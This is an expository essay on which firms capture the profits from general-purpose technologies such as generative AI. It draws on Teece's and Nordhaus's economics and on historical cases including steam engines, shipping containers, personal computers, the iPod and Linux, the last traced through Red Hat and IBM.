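# Who Profits from a General-Purpose Technology? Linux, Apps, Software Subscriptions and Generative AI

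## What does it mean to capture value from a general-purpose technology?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other material on request. It reached the general public in late 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. A long chain of companies now sells it or sells what it runs on, and it is not yet clear which of them will keep the profits. People who try to answer that question usually reason from an earlier episode in computing, most often one of these three: the spread of Linux, an operating system that anyone may use and change without buying a licence; the 2010s, when businesses of every kind built an app; and the shift from one-time software purchases to subscriptions, with the software delivered over the internet from rented computers ("the cloud").

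Paul Cormier, who used to run Red Hat, which sells a supported version of Linux to large organisations, compared AI to Linux in May 2024 (Raffo, 2024, *Ex-Red Hat CEO Paul Cormier*). He said AI was like Linux when he joined Red Hat in 2001, inventive but hard for large organisations to use. Red Hat's main Linux product took six years to make a profit, he said, and he expected "very few companies that are really AI companies", while every software company would use AI. Lorica (2026), in *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win*, expects open-weight models to displace closed ones much as Linux displaced Solaris, a commercial operating system. Lorica admits a bias towards open source and allows for another outcome, in which open models, like Android phones, get most of the usage, while closed models, like the iPhone, get most of the profit.

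The venture investor Bill Gurley argues in P3 Institute's *From Open Source Software to Open Source Strategy* that free software left Amazon's cloud business with no supplier that could charge it heavy licence fees, so "the operator wins, not the IP owner". He thinks the same logic holds for AI. Gurley's former firm was an early investor in Red Hat. The Linux Foundation's *We Have No Moat* also uses the history of open source to argue that open AI has no lasting protection from rivals, and Mark Zuckerberg has used Linux to argue for Meta's open-weight models.

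Other analyses start from cloud computing. *Cloud lessons for the AI era*, by the investment firm a16z, found that start-ups won more market share in applications than in the underlying infrastructure, and *Is AI Really Eating the World?* also expects value to flow to applications. *The app layer is a trap* disagrees, arguing that cheap cloud computing let a generation of software companies almost ignore hardware, whereas chips have taken about three quarters of new AI revenue. That figure comes from Apoorv Agrawal, an investor who has backed OpenAI and who told the Stanford Review that value would shift away from chips.

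Most of these people have a financial or career interest in the answer. They also define winning differently. Lorica's main forecast is about which models people will use, a16z counts market share, and Agrawal's figure for chips is a share of new revenue. A company can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

Under the usual definition, which the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave in 1995, a general-purpose technology has three properties: many industries use it, it keeps improving, and it makes it easier for those industries to invent new products and processes. Steam power, electricity and the internet are standard examples. The economist David Teece set a high bar for the label. Before ChatGPT was released, his paper *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018) put AI one rank lower, among "enabling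 technologies" that might one day qualify.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, have since reviewed the evidence for each property. Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely. A representative survey by the US Census Bureau found that about 17% of firms used some form of AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey, whose respondents come largely from big corporations, reported 88% in November 2025. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% did so daily. Baily and colleagues cite coding assistants and agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, as evidence that AI leads to further invention. As evidence of improvement, they cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. They call the overall evidence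 suggestive and expect the gains to depend on how fast companies reorganise. Engineers had the transistor by the end of the 1940s, but information technology did not produce a surge in productivity until some fifty years later.

The last of the three properties makes it hardest for an inventor to profit. When a hospital or a car maker uses the technology to invent something new, much of the resulting value goes to a business that has no contract with the original inventor. Economists call such benefits spillovers. Because of them, Teece wrote, pioneers can typically extract "only a tiny fraction of the value", and economists have tried to measure that fraction. Historical comparisons also support his claim. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* examined six industries with heavy capital costs, from railways to cloud computing, and concluded that the companies supplying the infrastructure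 mostly failed to capture the value it created. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, agrees about railways, electricity and telecoms, where investors lost money and society kept the benefit, but warns that generative AI may differ.

Such comparisons have limits. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, observe that economists have concentrated on what these technologies have in common, although each brings a distinct benefit: steam was a new source of power, and the internet made communication easier. The pace can differ too. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar said AI revenue was growing about three times as fast as revenue in the internet, mobile and cloud waves.

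### The four layers, and what one more request costs

AI reaches its users through four layers of supply.

- **Chips.** Companies such as Nvidia design processors that perform very many calculations at once.
- **Cloud computing.** Amazon, Microsoft, Google and smaller rivals buy the chips, install them in data centres and rent out their use.
- **Models.** OpenAI, Anthropic and others train AI models on rented or owned computers and sell access to them.
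- **Applications.** These are the products that people actually open, such as a coding assistant or a customer-service agent. Many of them send each request to another company's model.

Some companies work in several layers. Google designs chips, rents out computing, trains models and sells applications, and OpenAI sells ChatGPT, an application that runs on its own models. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide AI more finely, into eight parts, including data, source code, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and the people involved. Four layers are enough to trace payments, because they are the main points at which one company charges another.

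Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more customer or request. Once a developer has written a conventional program, delivering another copy costs almost nothing. But every answer from an AI model uses chip time and electricity. If two subscribers pay the same flat monthly fee and one asks ten times as many questions of the same kind, that subscriber costs roughly ten times as much to serve.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of supplying the product. A company that takes in $100 and spends $40 on supplying what it sold has a gross margin of 60%. Research, marketing and administration still have to come out of that 60%, and for a model company the research bill includes the very large cost of training the next model. Its gross margin can therefore look healthy while the company as a whole loses money. Revenue alone is a still weaker guide: Anthropic's operating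 losses in 2025 exceeded $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*

### Following one payment of $100

Suppose a small law firm would pay up to $300 a month for an application that drafts contracts, but the price is $100. The application company pays $50 of this to a model company. The model company pays $20 to a cloud company, which spends $12 on chips that cost $3 to make. Ignoring all other costs, the parties end up as follows.

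| Party | Receives | Pays out | Keeps | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | $300 of benefit | $100 | $200 | n/a |
| Application company | $100 | $50 | $50 | 50% |
| Model company | $50 | $20 | $30 | 60% |
| Cloud company | $20 | $12 | $8 | 40% |
| Chip company | $12 | $3 | $9 | 75% |

The value created is $297, the $300 benefit minus the $3 cost of making the chips. The customer keeps $200 of it, about two thirds, and this doesn't appear in any company's accounts. Among the sellers, the chip company has the highest margin but keeps only $9, while the application company keeps $50. The application company may still lose money after paying its programmers and sales staff.

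The four companies' revenues add up to $182, although the customer spent only $100, because the same dollars are counted in more than one company's revenue. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* relays a real example, calculated by the research group Exponential View, for the coding application Cursor. Of every $100 that a Cursor customer pays, roughly $60 goes to a model company, which passes roughly $30 on to a cloud company. The three companies' revenues add up to $190, but the amounts they keep ($40, $30 and $30) add up to $100.

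Now suppose that several model companies offer equally good models, and competition pushes the model company's fee down from $50 to $25. It still pays $20 for computing, so it keeps $5 instead of $30. If the application company can hold its price at $100, it keeps $75 instead of $50. If it has close rivals, its price may fall to $75, and then the law firm keeps $225. The value created is still $297 in either case, but in the second case the companies' combined revenue drops from $182 to $132. Industry revenue can therefore fall while the total benefit stays the same, or even grows, since a lower price also brings in customers who would not have paid $100. Those new customers need computing, so cloud and chip companies, whose products are complements to the model, may welcome cheaper models.

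A saving may not reach the end user. Kelkar (2026) writes in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* that the free-software movement of the last century set out to give freedom to computer users but ended up giving it to developers.

### Why inventors lose to others

The split in the example was an assumption, but Teece's work offers a way to explain how such splits come about. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 paper, Teece asked why companies that invent something so often see others profit from it, and he traced the outcome to three conditions.

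One factor is how easily rivals can copy the invention. Patents give considerable protection to a new chemical product, but competitors can "invent around" many other patents at modest cost. Secrecy works only if a company can sell the product without revealing how to make it, as Coca-Cola does with its syrup. Teece's example at the other extreme is the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for planning problems, which is almost impossible to protect.

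Who profits also depends on whether the market has settled on a standard design. Early in an industry's life, companies compete with very different designs. Later one design prevails, competition moves to price, and scale begins to matter. An inventor who committed early may be stuck with the wrong design. De Havilland put its Comet jet airliner into service in 1952, six years before Boeing's 707, but the Comet had technical and commercial flaws. Because de Havilland had already gone into production, it could not switch to the Boeing design that became the standard.

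The remaining condition is who owns the other things needed to make and sell the product, such as factories, sales channels, repair services and a reputation with buyers. Teece called these complementary assets. Some are generic, such as the equipment for making running shoes, and an inventor can hire them from many suppliers. Others are specialised. Few companies have these because they are expensive to build and their owner cannot recover the money if the product fails. Teece reasoned that if the invention is easy to copy and established firms monopolise a specialised asset, those firms could conceivably take all of the profit.

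His main case is the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. The British company EMI developed it and introduced it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was far more sophisticated than hospitals' existing equipment, and hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not supply. Rivals could take a scanner apart and copy its essential features. General Electric and another American company, Technicare, already had service staff and a reputation among hospitals. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead to Technicare, which General Electric soon overtook. EMI's Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979. That year, the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a takeover.

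Teece's example of the reverse is IBM's 1981 personal computer, which was a great success even though it had no advanced components. But he made that judgment in the 1980s. IBM had bought the operating system from Microsoft and the processor from Intel. Other manufacturers soon sold compatible machines with the same two parts, and over the following decade the profits from personal computers went largely to Microsoft and Intel.

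Teece's account reduces to three questions about any episode: what became cheap, what stayed scarce, and who owned the scarce thing? For the scanner, knowledge of how to build the machine became cheap to acquire, but trained support and hospitals' trust stayed scarce, and General Electric had both. For personal computers, the machine itself became cheap, but the operating system and processor that every compatible machine needed stayed scarce.

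People who apply this kind of reasoning to AI do not yet agree on the middle question. Teece noted in 2018 that much of the software for deep learning, the technique behind today's models, was already free, and he thought the advantage lay with whoever had large amounts of good data and a distinct product. Peterson points to the factories and distribution networks needed to turn an AI-assisted discovery into something a company can sell, and warns that their owners may take profits that model companies hope for. In Gurley's account, the operator is the company with the data centres.

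## How much have inventors kept of what earlier technologies were worth?

The best-known estimate is that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations. Most of the rest went to consumers, chiefly through lower prices. The estimate covers American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. It comes from a 2004 working paper by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, which NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* summarises. Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators kept only a tiny fraction.

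### How Nordhaus reached 2%

Nobody can add up the value of every innovation directly, so Nordhaus inferred the total from figures on productivity, prices and profits.

1. Productivity growth shows how far the cost of producing a unit of output has fallen. Nordhaus treated that fall as the value innovation had created.
2. If rivals could copy every innovation at once, prices would fall as fast as costs. When innovators hold back part of the saving, prices fall by less, and the difference turns up as profit above the ordinary return on capital. Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first keep about 7% of the saving.
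3. This extra profit fades as rivals catch up and patents expire. Nordhaus judged that it shrinks by about 20% a year.
4. Dividing the present value of the shrinking profit by the present value of the whole saving gives the innovators' share.

Suppose an innovation saves society $100 a year forever. The innovator keeps $7 of that in the first year, and this profit falls by 20% each year. At an illustrative discount rate of 10% a year, the whole saving is worth $100 ÷ 0.10, or $1,000 today. The innovator's part is worth $7 ÷ (0.10 + 0.20), or about $23, which is 2.3% of the total. In general, the innovator's share is *a* × *r* ÷ (*r* + *d*), where *a* is the share kept in the first year, *r* is the discount rate and *d* is the rate at which the profit falls.

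The erosion rate is the least certain number in the estimate. Halving it to 10% raises the share in the example to 3.5%, and with no erosion the innovator would still keep only 7%, so the low starting share matters more than the exact speed of decline. A more basic objection is that productivity also rises for reasons no company can charge for, such as publicly funded research, which makes innovators' share look smaller than it was. But official statistics also miss some of the benefit people get from new products, and counting it would shrink the share further. The method counts only profit above the ordinary return, so an engineer's salary or share options appear as costs even when they are a reward for invention.

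The main weakness of the 2.2% figure as a guide to any one company is that it is an average over thousands of firms, most of which faced close competitors. By the same arithmetic, a company that starts with half of the saving and loses only 5% of its profit a year would keep a third of the value. The data also stop in 2001, before Google and Apple earned most of their profits.

Teece (2018), in *Enabling Technology, Social Returns to Innovation, and Antitrust*, says the returns to society are at least three times the returns to the innovator. Nordhaus's figure implies a ratio of about 45 to one. The two claims are compatible because Teece's figure is a minimum, but a reader who saw only his could suppose that innovators keep a quarter or a third of the returns. In the *CPI Antitrust Chronicle*, Teece uses the gap between returns to society and returns to innovators to argue that companies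 will invest far too little in innovation without government support. NBER's summary suggests that part of the dot-com bubble may have come from investors overestimating how much of their innovations' value internet companies could keep.

### Steam: a large share of a small saving

James Watt's separate condenser, patented in 1769, made steam engines far more efficient. By 1780 his engines did at least four times as much work per bushel of coal as the average engine of 1769. His business partner, Matthew Boulton, helped persuade Parliament in 1775 to extend the patent until 1800. The Mises Institute, which opposes such monopolies, attributes the extension to Boulton's connections.

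The partners asked customers for a third of the money they saved on coal. They calculated the saving by estimating how much coal an older engine would have burned on the same job and subtracting what theirs burned. One third is about 15 times Nordhaus's average.

Mechanical power became cheap, but the legal right to use the condenser stayed scarce and belonged to Boulton and Watt. The Cornish copper mines supplied most of the firm's early profits, but their owners fought the payments for months and threatened to buy engines from a rival family, the Hornblowers. Boulton called the dispute "Boulton and Watt against all Cornwall", according to Smiles's *Lives of Boulton and Watt*. The mine owners held off buying from the Hornblowers partly because the family had not yet got an engine to work satisfactorily. In 1799, all four judges in a dispute with the Hornblowers found for Watt, according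 to Bottomley's *The British patent system during the Industrial Revolution, 1700-1852* (2016).

Yet the saving that Boulton and Watt took a third of was small compared with what steam was later worth. Boldrin and Levine, in *Against Intellectual Monopoly*, count about 2,250 steam engines in Britain in 1800, only 449 of them Boulton and Watt's. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann calculated that British national income that year would have been only 0.1% lower without Watt's engine (cited in Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam*, 2010). Steam capacity then grew from at most 35,000 horsepower in 1800 to about 160,000 in 1830. A comparable study cited by Teece found that in 1865, 65 years after Watt's patent expired, railways saved Britain between 7% and 11% of its national income.

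Boldrin and Levine argue that the patent delayed this growth. If they are right, the partners earned their share partly by keeping the total down. Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, reply that high-pressure engines came late for other reasons, including a widespread belief that they were too dangerous. Another defence of Watt, *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, uses new archive material to show that the partners were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license.

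### Containers: a saving that nobody could fence off

Before the 1950s, gangs of dockworkers loaded ships piece by piece, which could take days. In 1956 Malcom McLean, the founder of the shipping company SeaLand, launched the first container ship, the *Ideal-X*. Its cargo could move between truck, train and ship without anyone unpacking it. Teece cites an econometric study of 22 rich countries which found that adopting containers between 1967 and 1982 raised the value of trade by 1,240%, after allowing for trade agreements.

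In his 2025 Colossus essay *AI Will Not Make You Rich*, the retired venture investor Jerry Neumann could find only two people who grew rich from containerisation itself. One was McLean, who sold SeaLand to the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds in 1969. The other was the shipping magnate Daniel Ludwig, who put $8.5 million into McLean's business in 1965 at $8.50 a share and sold four years later at $50. Neumann relies heavily on Marc Levinson's history *The Box*.

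The advantages of the container were obvious, so every large shipping line entered the business from about 1965. Containers carried less than 1% of trade in 1968, but the lines were adding ships faster than cargo grew, and a price war followed. McLean might have protected SeaLand with a proprietary container or exclusive control of ports, but competitors and regulators moved too fast. A US government agency began work on standard containers in 1958, only two years after the first voyage. Shipbuilders did well for a while, as shipping lines spent about $10 billion on container ships between 1967 and 1972. Some lines, such as Maersk and Evergreen, became very large, but only after years of mergers and thin profits.

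Moving goods became cheap, but the shipping lines owned nothing scarce enough to let them keep the savings. Neumann says the savings went to companies that shipped goods, especially those whose business already depended on low prices and high volume, and to their customers. IKEA's flat-packed furniture fitted neatly into containers, and the company grew from a provincial Scandinavian retailer in 1972 into the world's largest furniture seller by 2008. Walmart held less stock because deliveries were more predictable. Sears and Woolworth declined, however, and North Carolina furniture makers that began importing cheap pieces from China eventually lost their business to those suppliers.

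Neumann says little about American dockworkers' unions, which did hold something scarce, the power to shut a port completely. *Predicting the effects of AI on labor markets* (Greenspun, 2026), a personal blog post about Levinson's book, reports that the unions used this power to win their members a large share of the expected profits, some of it as pay for not working. Non-union workers in the old trade got nothing.

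### The personal computer and the iPod: the same parts, different winners

Intel produced the first microprocessor in 1971 but could not keep its prices high for long. Its 8080 chip had a list price of $360. Around 1975 a rival, MOS Technologies, began selling a processor for $25, and Intel had to cut its prices. Intel gained a lasting advantage later, when its processor and Microsoft's operating system became the two scarce parts of every IBM-compatible machine.

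In *Who profits from innovation in global value chains?*, Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden measured how much gross profit companies made on electronic products in 2005. They took lists of components and prices from companies that dismantle such products, estimated how much the brand owner received from distributors, and compared the suppliers' published accounts. One product they studied was a Hewlett-Packard (HP) notebook computer that sold in shops for $1,399. HP received about $1,189 and paid $856 to have it made, which left a gross profit of $333. Microsoft and Intel together made a gross profit of about $238, or about 20% of what HP received.

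HP's $333 overstates how well it did, because it leaves out the costs of research, marketing and administration. The table therefore also shows the operating margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting those costs too. The figures are for whole companies in 2005.

| Company | Part in the product | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Notebook: operating system | 84.8% | 36.6% |
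| Intel | Notebook: processor | 59.4% | 31.1% |
| HP | Notebook: brand | 23.4% | 4.0% |
| HP's assemblers (average) | Notebook: assembly | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| PortalPlayer | iPod: main chip | 44.8% | 20.4% |
| Apple | iPod: brand, design and software | 29.0% | 11.8% |
| Toshiba | iPod: hard drive | 26.5% | 3.8% |
| Inventec Appliances | iPod: assembly | 8.5% | 3.1% |

Each computer maker had less than 20% of the world market, while Microsoft had over 90% of its market and Intel 80%, so the makers had little bargaining power with either company.

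The iPod, Apple's portable music player, used many of the same kinds of parts, but Apple organised the business differently. Dedrick and colleagues broke down the $299 shop price of a 2005 model with a 30-gigabyte drive. About $45 went to the retailer and $30 to the distributor. The factory cost was $144, leaving Apple a gross profit of $80, or 36% of the $224 it received. Toshiba's hard drive cost about $73, half the factory cost, but industry interviews suggested that Toshiba's gross margin on the drive was 20% or less, or at most $15.

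Small companies had been selling digital music players since 1998, and hard drives, assembly and music files were all fairly easy to get by the time the iPod arrived. Other companies could not match how smoothly the iPod worked with Apple's own software and, from 2003, with Apple's legal shop for single songs. Songs from the shop had copying restrictions that made it costly to switch to another brand of player, and accessory makers had to pay Apple to use the iPod's connector. Patents mattered much less, since Apple could settle a claim from Creative, an earlier maker of players, for $100 million and keep selling the iPod.

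PortalPlayer's higher margin in the table shows why one good year can mislead. Companies assembling iPods for Apple bought 93% of what PortalPlayer sold. In 2006 Apple began designing iPods without PortalPlayer's chips, and Nvidia bought the weakened company.

These figures show how the sellers divided the price, so they can't be compared with Nordhaus's 2%, which also counts the benefit to buyers. The two products also differed less than the iPod's fame suggests. The gap in gross margin between iPods and notebooks was well within the normal spread, and Apple's operating margin in 2004 was close to the 11.5% average for large electronics companies. Only Microsoft and Intel earned exceptionally high profits. The study also found that by 2005 there were so many capable factories that assemblers had little bargaining power, contrary to the prediction in Teece's 1986 article that profits would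 flow to low-cost manufacturers if American companies only designed products.

### Why a technology with many uses is hard to charge for

Apple sold a finished product to its users, but the inventor of a general-purpose technology usually sells an ingredient to other businesses. Teece argued in a 2018 paper that this puts such inventors in an especially weak position. His clearest example is the British glassmaker Pilkington, which in 1959 introduced the float process, a way of making flat glass by floating it on molten metal. By 1974 the process had cut production costs by about 75% compared with the older method. Pilkington had strong patents, but it was a family company that could not build factories worldwide, so it licensed the process to other manufacturers for 6% of their revenue.

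That could be very little. If a sheet of glass used to cost $100 to make and now costs $25, and competition pushes the price down until it just covers the cost and the royalty, the sheet sells for about $26.60. The royalty is $1.60, about 2% of the $75 saving. This leaves out what Pilkington earned from glass it made itself.

Pilkington was too small to build everything needed to exploit a technology with so many uses, as a single company usually is. An inventor in this position also has less bargaining power, because customers in distant industries know it is unlikely to enter their industries and compete with them. Teece concludes that the more industries can use a technology, the smaller the share of its value the inventor is likely to collect.

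Inventors may also fail to see what an invention is worth, or be unable to act on it. AT&T's Bell Labs developed and patented the transistor, but AT&T licensed it widely and almost free of charge. As a large buyer of telephone equipment, AT&T seems to have expected to gain from competition among its licensees. It was also heavily regulated, which made it harder to enter other businesses. Teece adds that component suppliers find it hard to charge each buyer according to how much that buyer benefits. A patented technology on a phone chip might add $100 to what the average customer would pay for the phone, but its owner has to bargain with the chip or phone maker for a share of that, and may have to sue companies that use the technology without paying. *Profiting from Enabling Technologies?*, by Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues, likewise treats technologies with many applications as a separate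 problem that calls for different business models.

There are large exceptions, and Teece's theory allows for them. He expects profits to go to whoever owns the bottleneck, a part that the whole system needs and nobody else can readily supply. Microsoft held one for decades, and its technology was about as widely used as any. Hospitals, banks and design studios all bought Windows, so Microsoft did not need to enter their industries. Genentech, a pioneer in using biotechnology to develop drugs, was still the second-largest company in its field 30 years later. Google pays for technology that other companies use and earns the money back from advertising on searches. Low average returns therefore do not prove that the leading company in a new technology will earn little. Its profits depend on whether it owns a bottleneck and for how long. Teece warns that bottlenecks are hard to identify in advance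 and can move, as IBM found when control of the personal computer passed to its suppliers.

### The trouble with picking a precedent

The container can be cited as evidence that inventors rarely profit, and Microsoft as evidence for the opposite. Neumann gives a reason to prefer the container as a guide to AI. Everybody saw the point of containers immediately, just as everybody has been talking about AI, whereas microprocessors surprised established companies. The *New York Times* mentioned personal computers only four times in 1976, the year Apple was founded, and this lack of attention gave start-ups years to grow before IBM arrived. His explanation is plausible, but he bases it mainly on two cases whose outcomes he knew when he chose them. Surprise also cannot be the whole explanation, since Boulton and Watt collected their third from customers who fully understood what they were paying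 for.

British inventors during the industrial revolution were far more likely than men in general to die wealthy. Bottomley (2019), in *The returns to invention during the British industrial revolution*, examined records of the estates people left. Of 422 inventors who died between 1800 and 1870, 61% left more than £1,000, compared with 5% to 6% of all adult men. One in seven left £50,000 or more, compared with one man in 650. A few memorable cases had persuaded generations of writers that inventors went unrewarded. Richard Trevithick, who pioneered high-pressure steam, died poor despite his patents, as did John Kay and James Hargreaves, who invented textile machines.

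Many of these inventors might have been rich without inventing anything, so Bottomley also looked up their brothers, who had similar upbringings and often similar occupations. The 28 wealthiest inventors in that comparison had 52 brothers on record, of whom 23 left less than £200 and only six left at least £50,000. Brothers can differ in talent, and a list of known inventors is likely to miss people whose inventions failed, but this is much better evidence than a few famous cases of inventors who died poor.

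Bottomley's account of inventors is consistent with Nordhaus's 2% figure. An inventor who kept 2% of the value of an invention worth £5 million would have had £100,000, a fortune at the time, even though other people received the other 98%. Similarly, a small share of an enormous total may still be a great deal of money for investors in an AI company, but whether it is a good return depends on what they paid for it.

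How much an inventor kept can also depend on when you measure it. McLean was rich when he left SeaLand in 1969, and he bought another shipping line in 1978. That line was bankrupt by 1986, and McLean declared personal bankruptcy soon afterwards.

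## Who made money from Linux?

Most of the money Linux helped to make went to companies that used it rather than companies that sold it. Red Hat, the most successful seller, made an operating profit of $512 million in its last full year as an independent company. In roughly the same year, Amazon's cloud business, which runs largely on Linux, made $7.3 billion and Google's parent company made $26.3 billion, both without paying a licence fee for Linux.

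### A free alternative to an expensive system

An operating system is the software that lets programs use a computer's processor, memory and disks. In August 1991 Linus Torvalds, a student at the University of Helsinki, announced that he was writing a free one as a hobby. Torvalds wrote the core, and many of the other parts came from GNU, a project the American programmer Richard Stallman started in 1983 to build a free replacement for Unix, the operating system then common on powerful computers.

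At first, Torvalds forbade anyone to charge for copies of Linux. In 1992 he adopted GNU's General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Anyone who distributes a changed version must give the recipients its source code on the same terms. A company could therefore sell Linux, but it could not stop its customers from giving copies away.

Sun Microsystems, Hewlett-Packard (HP) and IBM each sold its own version of Unix, usually on servers built around its own processors. Linux worked much like Unix but ran on ordinary computers with Intel processors, so a customer who switched could save on both the software and the machine. Intel's vice-president for information technology said the company had saved $200 million by replacing Unix servers with Intel-based ones running Linux, according to CIOL's *Intel, Amazon.com credit Linux for huge savings*.

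Sun had the most to lose from Linux. Around 2000, it received 39% of spending on Unix servers, while Linux server revenue was growing by 178% a year, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by *The Register* and Linux Today. Sun's market value peaked at more than $200 billion that year, and in 2009 Oracle agreed to buy the company for $7.4 billion.

ServerWatch's *The State of Enterprise Unix* reported that Unix servers brought in $4.3 billion in the second quarter of 2006, or 35% of the server market. By the third quarter of 2013 the figure was $1.3 billion, against $3.4 billion for Linux servers and $6.1 billion for Windows servers, according to *Linux Server Revenues Rise as UNIX Falls in 3Q13* (Kerner, 2013). Unix lost customers to Microsoft's Windows, which was not free, as well as to Linux. Both systems benefited from cheap Intel-type processors, which Datamation reported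 were in more than 96% of servers shipped in 2009. These revenue figures are for sales of computers, so the "Linux" revenue went mainly to hardware makers and their suppliers.

### What investors expected in 1999

Red Hat, founded in 1993, sold packaged versions of Linux. Its share price rose 272% on its first day of trading in August 1999, which valued the company at $3.48 billion. The Register's *Wall Street votes for Linux in Red Hat IPO* (1999) reported that Red Hat had sold $2.8 million of products and services in a recent quarter and lost $2.1 million. At that rate of sales, investors were valuing the company at about 310 times its annual revenue.

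VA Linux Systems, which sold computers with Linux installed, followed in December. *VA Linux rockets on debut* (Richtmyer, 1999) reported that the company offered its shares at $30 and trading opened at $299. The shares closed almost 700% above the offer price, a record for a first day. But VA Linux assembled its machines from parts any manufacturer could buy, and Dell and others could install Linux just as easily. VA Linux stopped making computers in 2001.

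Torvalds had received share options from both companies as thanks for creating Linux. They were briefly worth about $20 million.

### Why IBM spent money on a free product

IBM announced in December 2000 that it would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year. IBM sold its own version of Unix, AIX, so it was helping a free competitor to one of its products.

IBM wanted to use Linux to sell its services, servers and other software. One of its regional executives said in February 2001 that the company hoped to "wrap" these around Linux programs (Webster 2001, *Australian IT*). A customer who paid nothing for the operating system would have more to spend on IBM's other products and services.

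The software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky explained the reasoning in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002). Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises. A company therefore gains when competition among suppliers pushes down the price of its product's complements. Spolsky's advice was "Commoditize your complements." Microsoft had done this to the personal computer in the 1980s by keeping the right to license its operating system to IBM's rivals.

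When a complement gets cheaper, some sellers benefit more than others. Suppose a buyer has $10,000 to spend on a server and its operating system. The hardware costs $6,000 and the system $4,000. Then an equally good free system becomes available.

| | Before | Free system, many hardware makers | Free system, one hardware maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | $4,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Hardware | $6,000 | $6,000 | Up to $10,000 |
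| Left for the buyer | $0 | $4,000 | As little as $0 |

If many manufacturers sell interchangeable servers, one that raises its price to $7,000 will lose the order to a rival that still charges $6,000, so the buyer keeps the $4,000. The manufacturers may sell more servers, since buyers can now afford more, but competition keeps the profit per server low. If only one manufacturer can supply the hardware the buyer needs, it can raise its price to as much as $10,000 and take the whole saving. The seller of the old operating system loses its $4,000 in both cases.

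VA Linux was one of many hardware makers. IBM also had competitors in smaller servers, but it alone made its mainframes, the large machines that banks and airlines depend on. Vaughan-Nichols reported in *IBM and Linux* that IBM was encouraging customers to replace groups of small Linux servers with a mainframe that cost about $400,000. An executive at Sun, which was competing for the same customers, objected that this made no financial sense because a small Linux server cost only $1,000 to $2,000.

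IBM's earnings from this strategy are hard to measure. An IBM senior vice-president said the company had recovered most of the $1 billion within a year through sales of software and systems. But two industry analysts told Vaughan-Nichols that the spending figure covered a division that also worked on AIX, and IBM refused to say how much had gone to Linux alone. One of the analysts thought a few mainframe sales might explain much of the return. According to eWeek, IBM later reported $1 billion of revenue in 2002 from Linux-related hardware, software and services, and again declined to break the figure down. That was revenue rather than profit, and only a little over 1% of IBM's total of about $81 billion. Some of the customers behind these sales would presumably have bought from IBM anyway.

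The developers of the free software did not necessarily receive much of the money. Webster (2005), in *ZDNet*, relayed a complaint that little of IBM's billion had reached the people behind several projects on which its Linux business relied, including Apache and MySQL. In its own history, IBM emphasises that it contributed code and engineers to Linux and helped set up the foundations that support Apache and other projects.

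Spolsky thought Sun applied the same strategy badly. It supported free software, which made sense for a company that sold hardware. But it also promoted Java, which let the same program run on any make of computer and so made Sun's hardware easier to replace. If software and hardware both became commodities, Sun would have nothing scarce left to sell. Spolsky's explanations are less convincing where he has to guess at a company's motives. He argued that the browser company Netscape released its source code to make browsers cheap, then conceded that its managers may simply have gone along with their programmers.

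### How Red Hat charged for free software

Red Hat's customers could legally get almost the same software for free, but they paid for a subscription that saved them work and reduced their risk. Red Hat's *Financial Results for Fiscal Year 2014* describes what the subscription included.

The first benefit was a tested version of Linux that stayed stable for years. Programmers were constantly changing Linux and the thousands of programs that run on it. Red Hat chose versions that worked together, tested the combination and supplied security updates without altering the basic system. A bank could keep its servers running for years without checking every change itself.

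Subscribers could also call for help, and those on the most expensive plans could expect a response within an hour at any time of day. A company whose orders stop when its servers fail may consider several hundred dollars a server cheap for this service.

Certification was harder for a rival to copy. Software companies such as SAP and Oracle, and hardware makers such as Dell and HP, tested their products with Red Hat's system and agreed to support the combination. If a customer ran SAP's accounting software on an uncertified version of Linux, SAP might not help when something went wrong. Each new certification gave customers another reason to choose Red Hat, and its growing customer base gave other companies more reason to certify their products.

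The subscription also gave customers some legal protection against claims that the software infringed someone else's intellectual property. Such claims became a real concern in 2003, when the software company SCO sued IBM, alleging that Linux contained SCO's Unix code, and sent warning letters to about 1,500 large companies. SCO turned out not to own the Unix copyrights it relied on, but Linux users couldn't be sure of that at the time.

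Trust and certification thus became Red Hat's complementary assets, to use Teece's term, much as trained service staff had been General Electric's in the scanner business. They only partly protected Red Hat from copies of its system. A volunteer project called CentOS took Red Hat's published source code, removed the trademarks and gave away an almost identical system. In 2006 Oracle started selling support for its own near-copy for less than Red Hat charged. Red Hat took over the sponsorship of CentOS in 2014 and announced in 2020 that it would end the free version in its existing form. In 2023 it stopped publishing the exact source code of its main product and provided it only to customers and partners. The GPL allows this because its requirement to share source code covers only people who receive the software.

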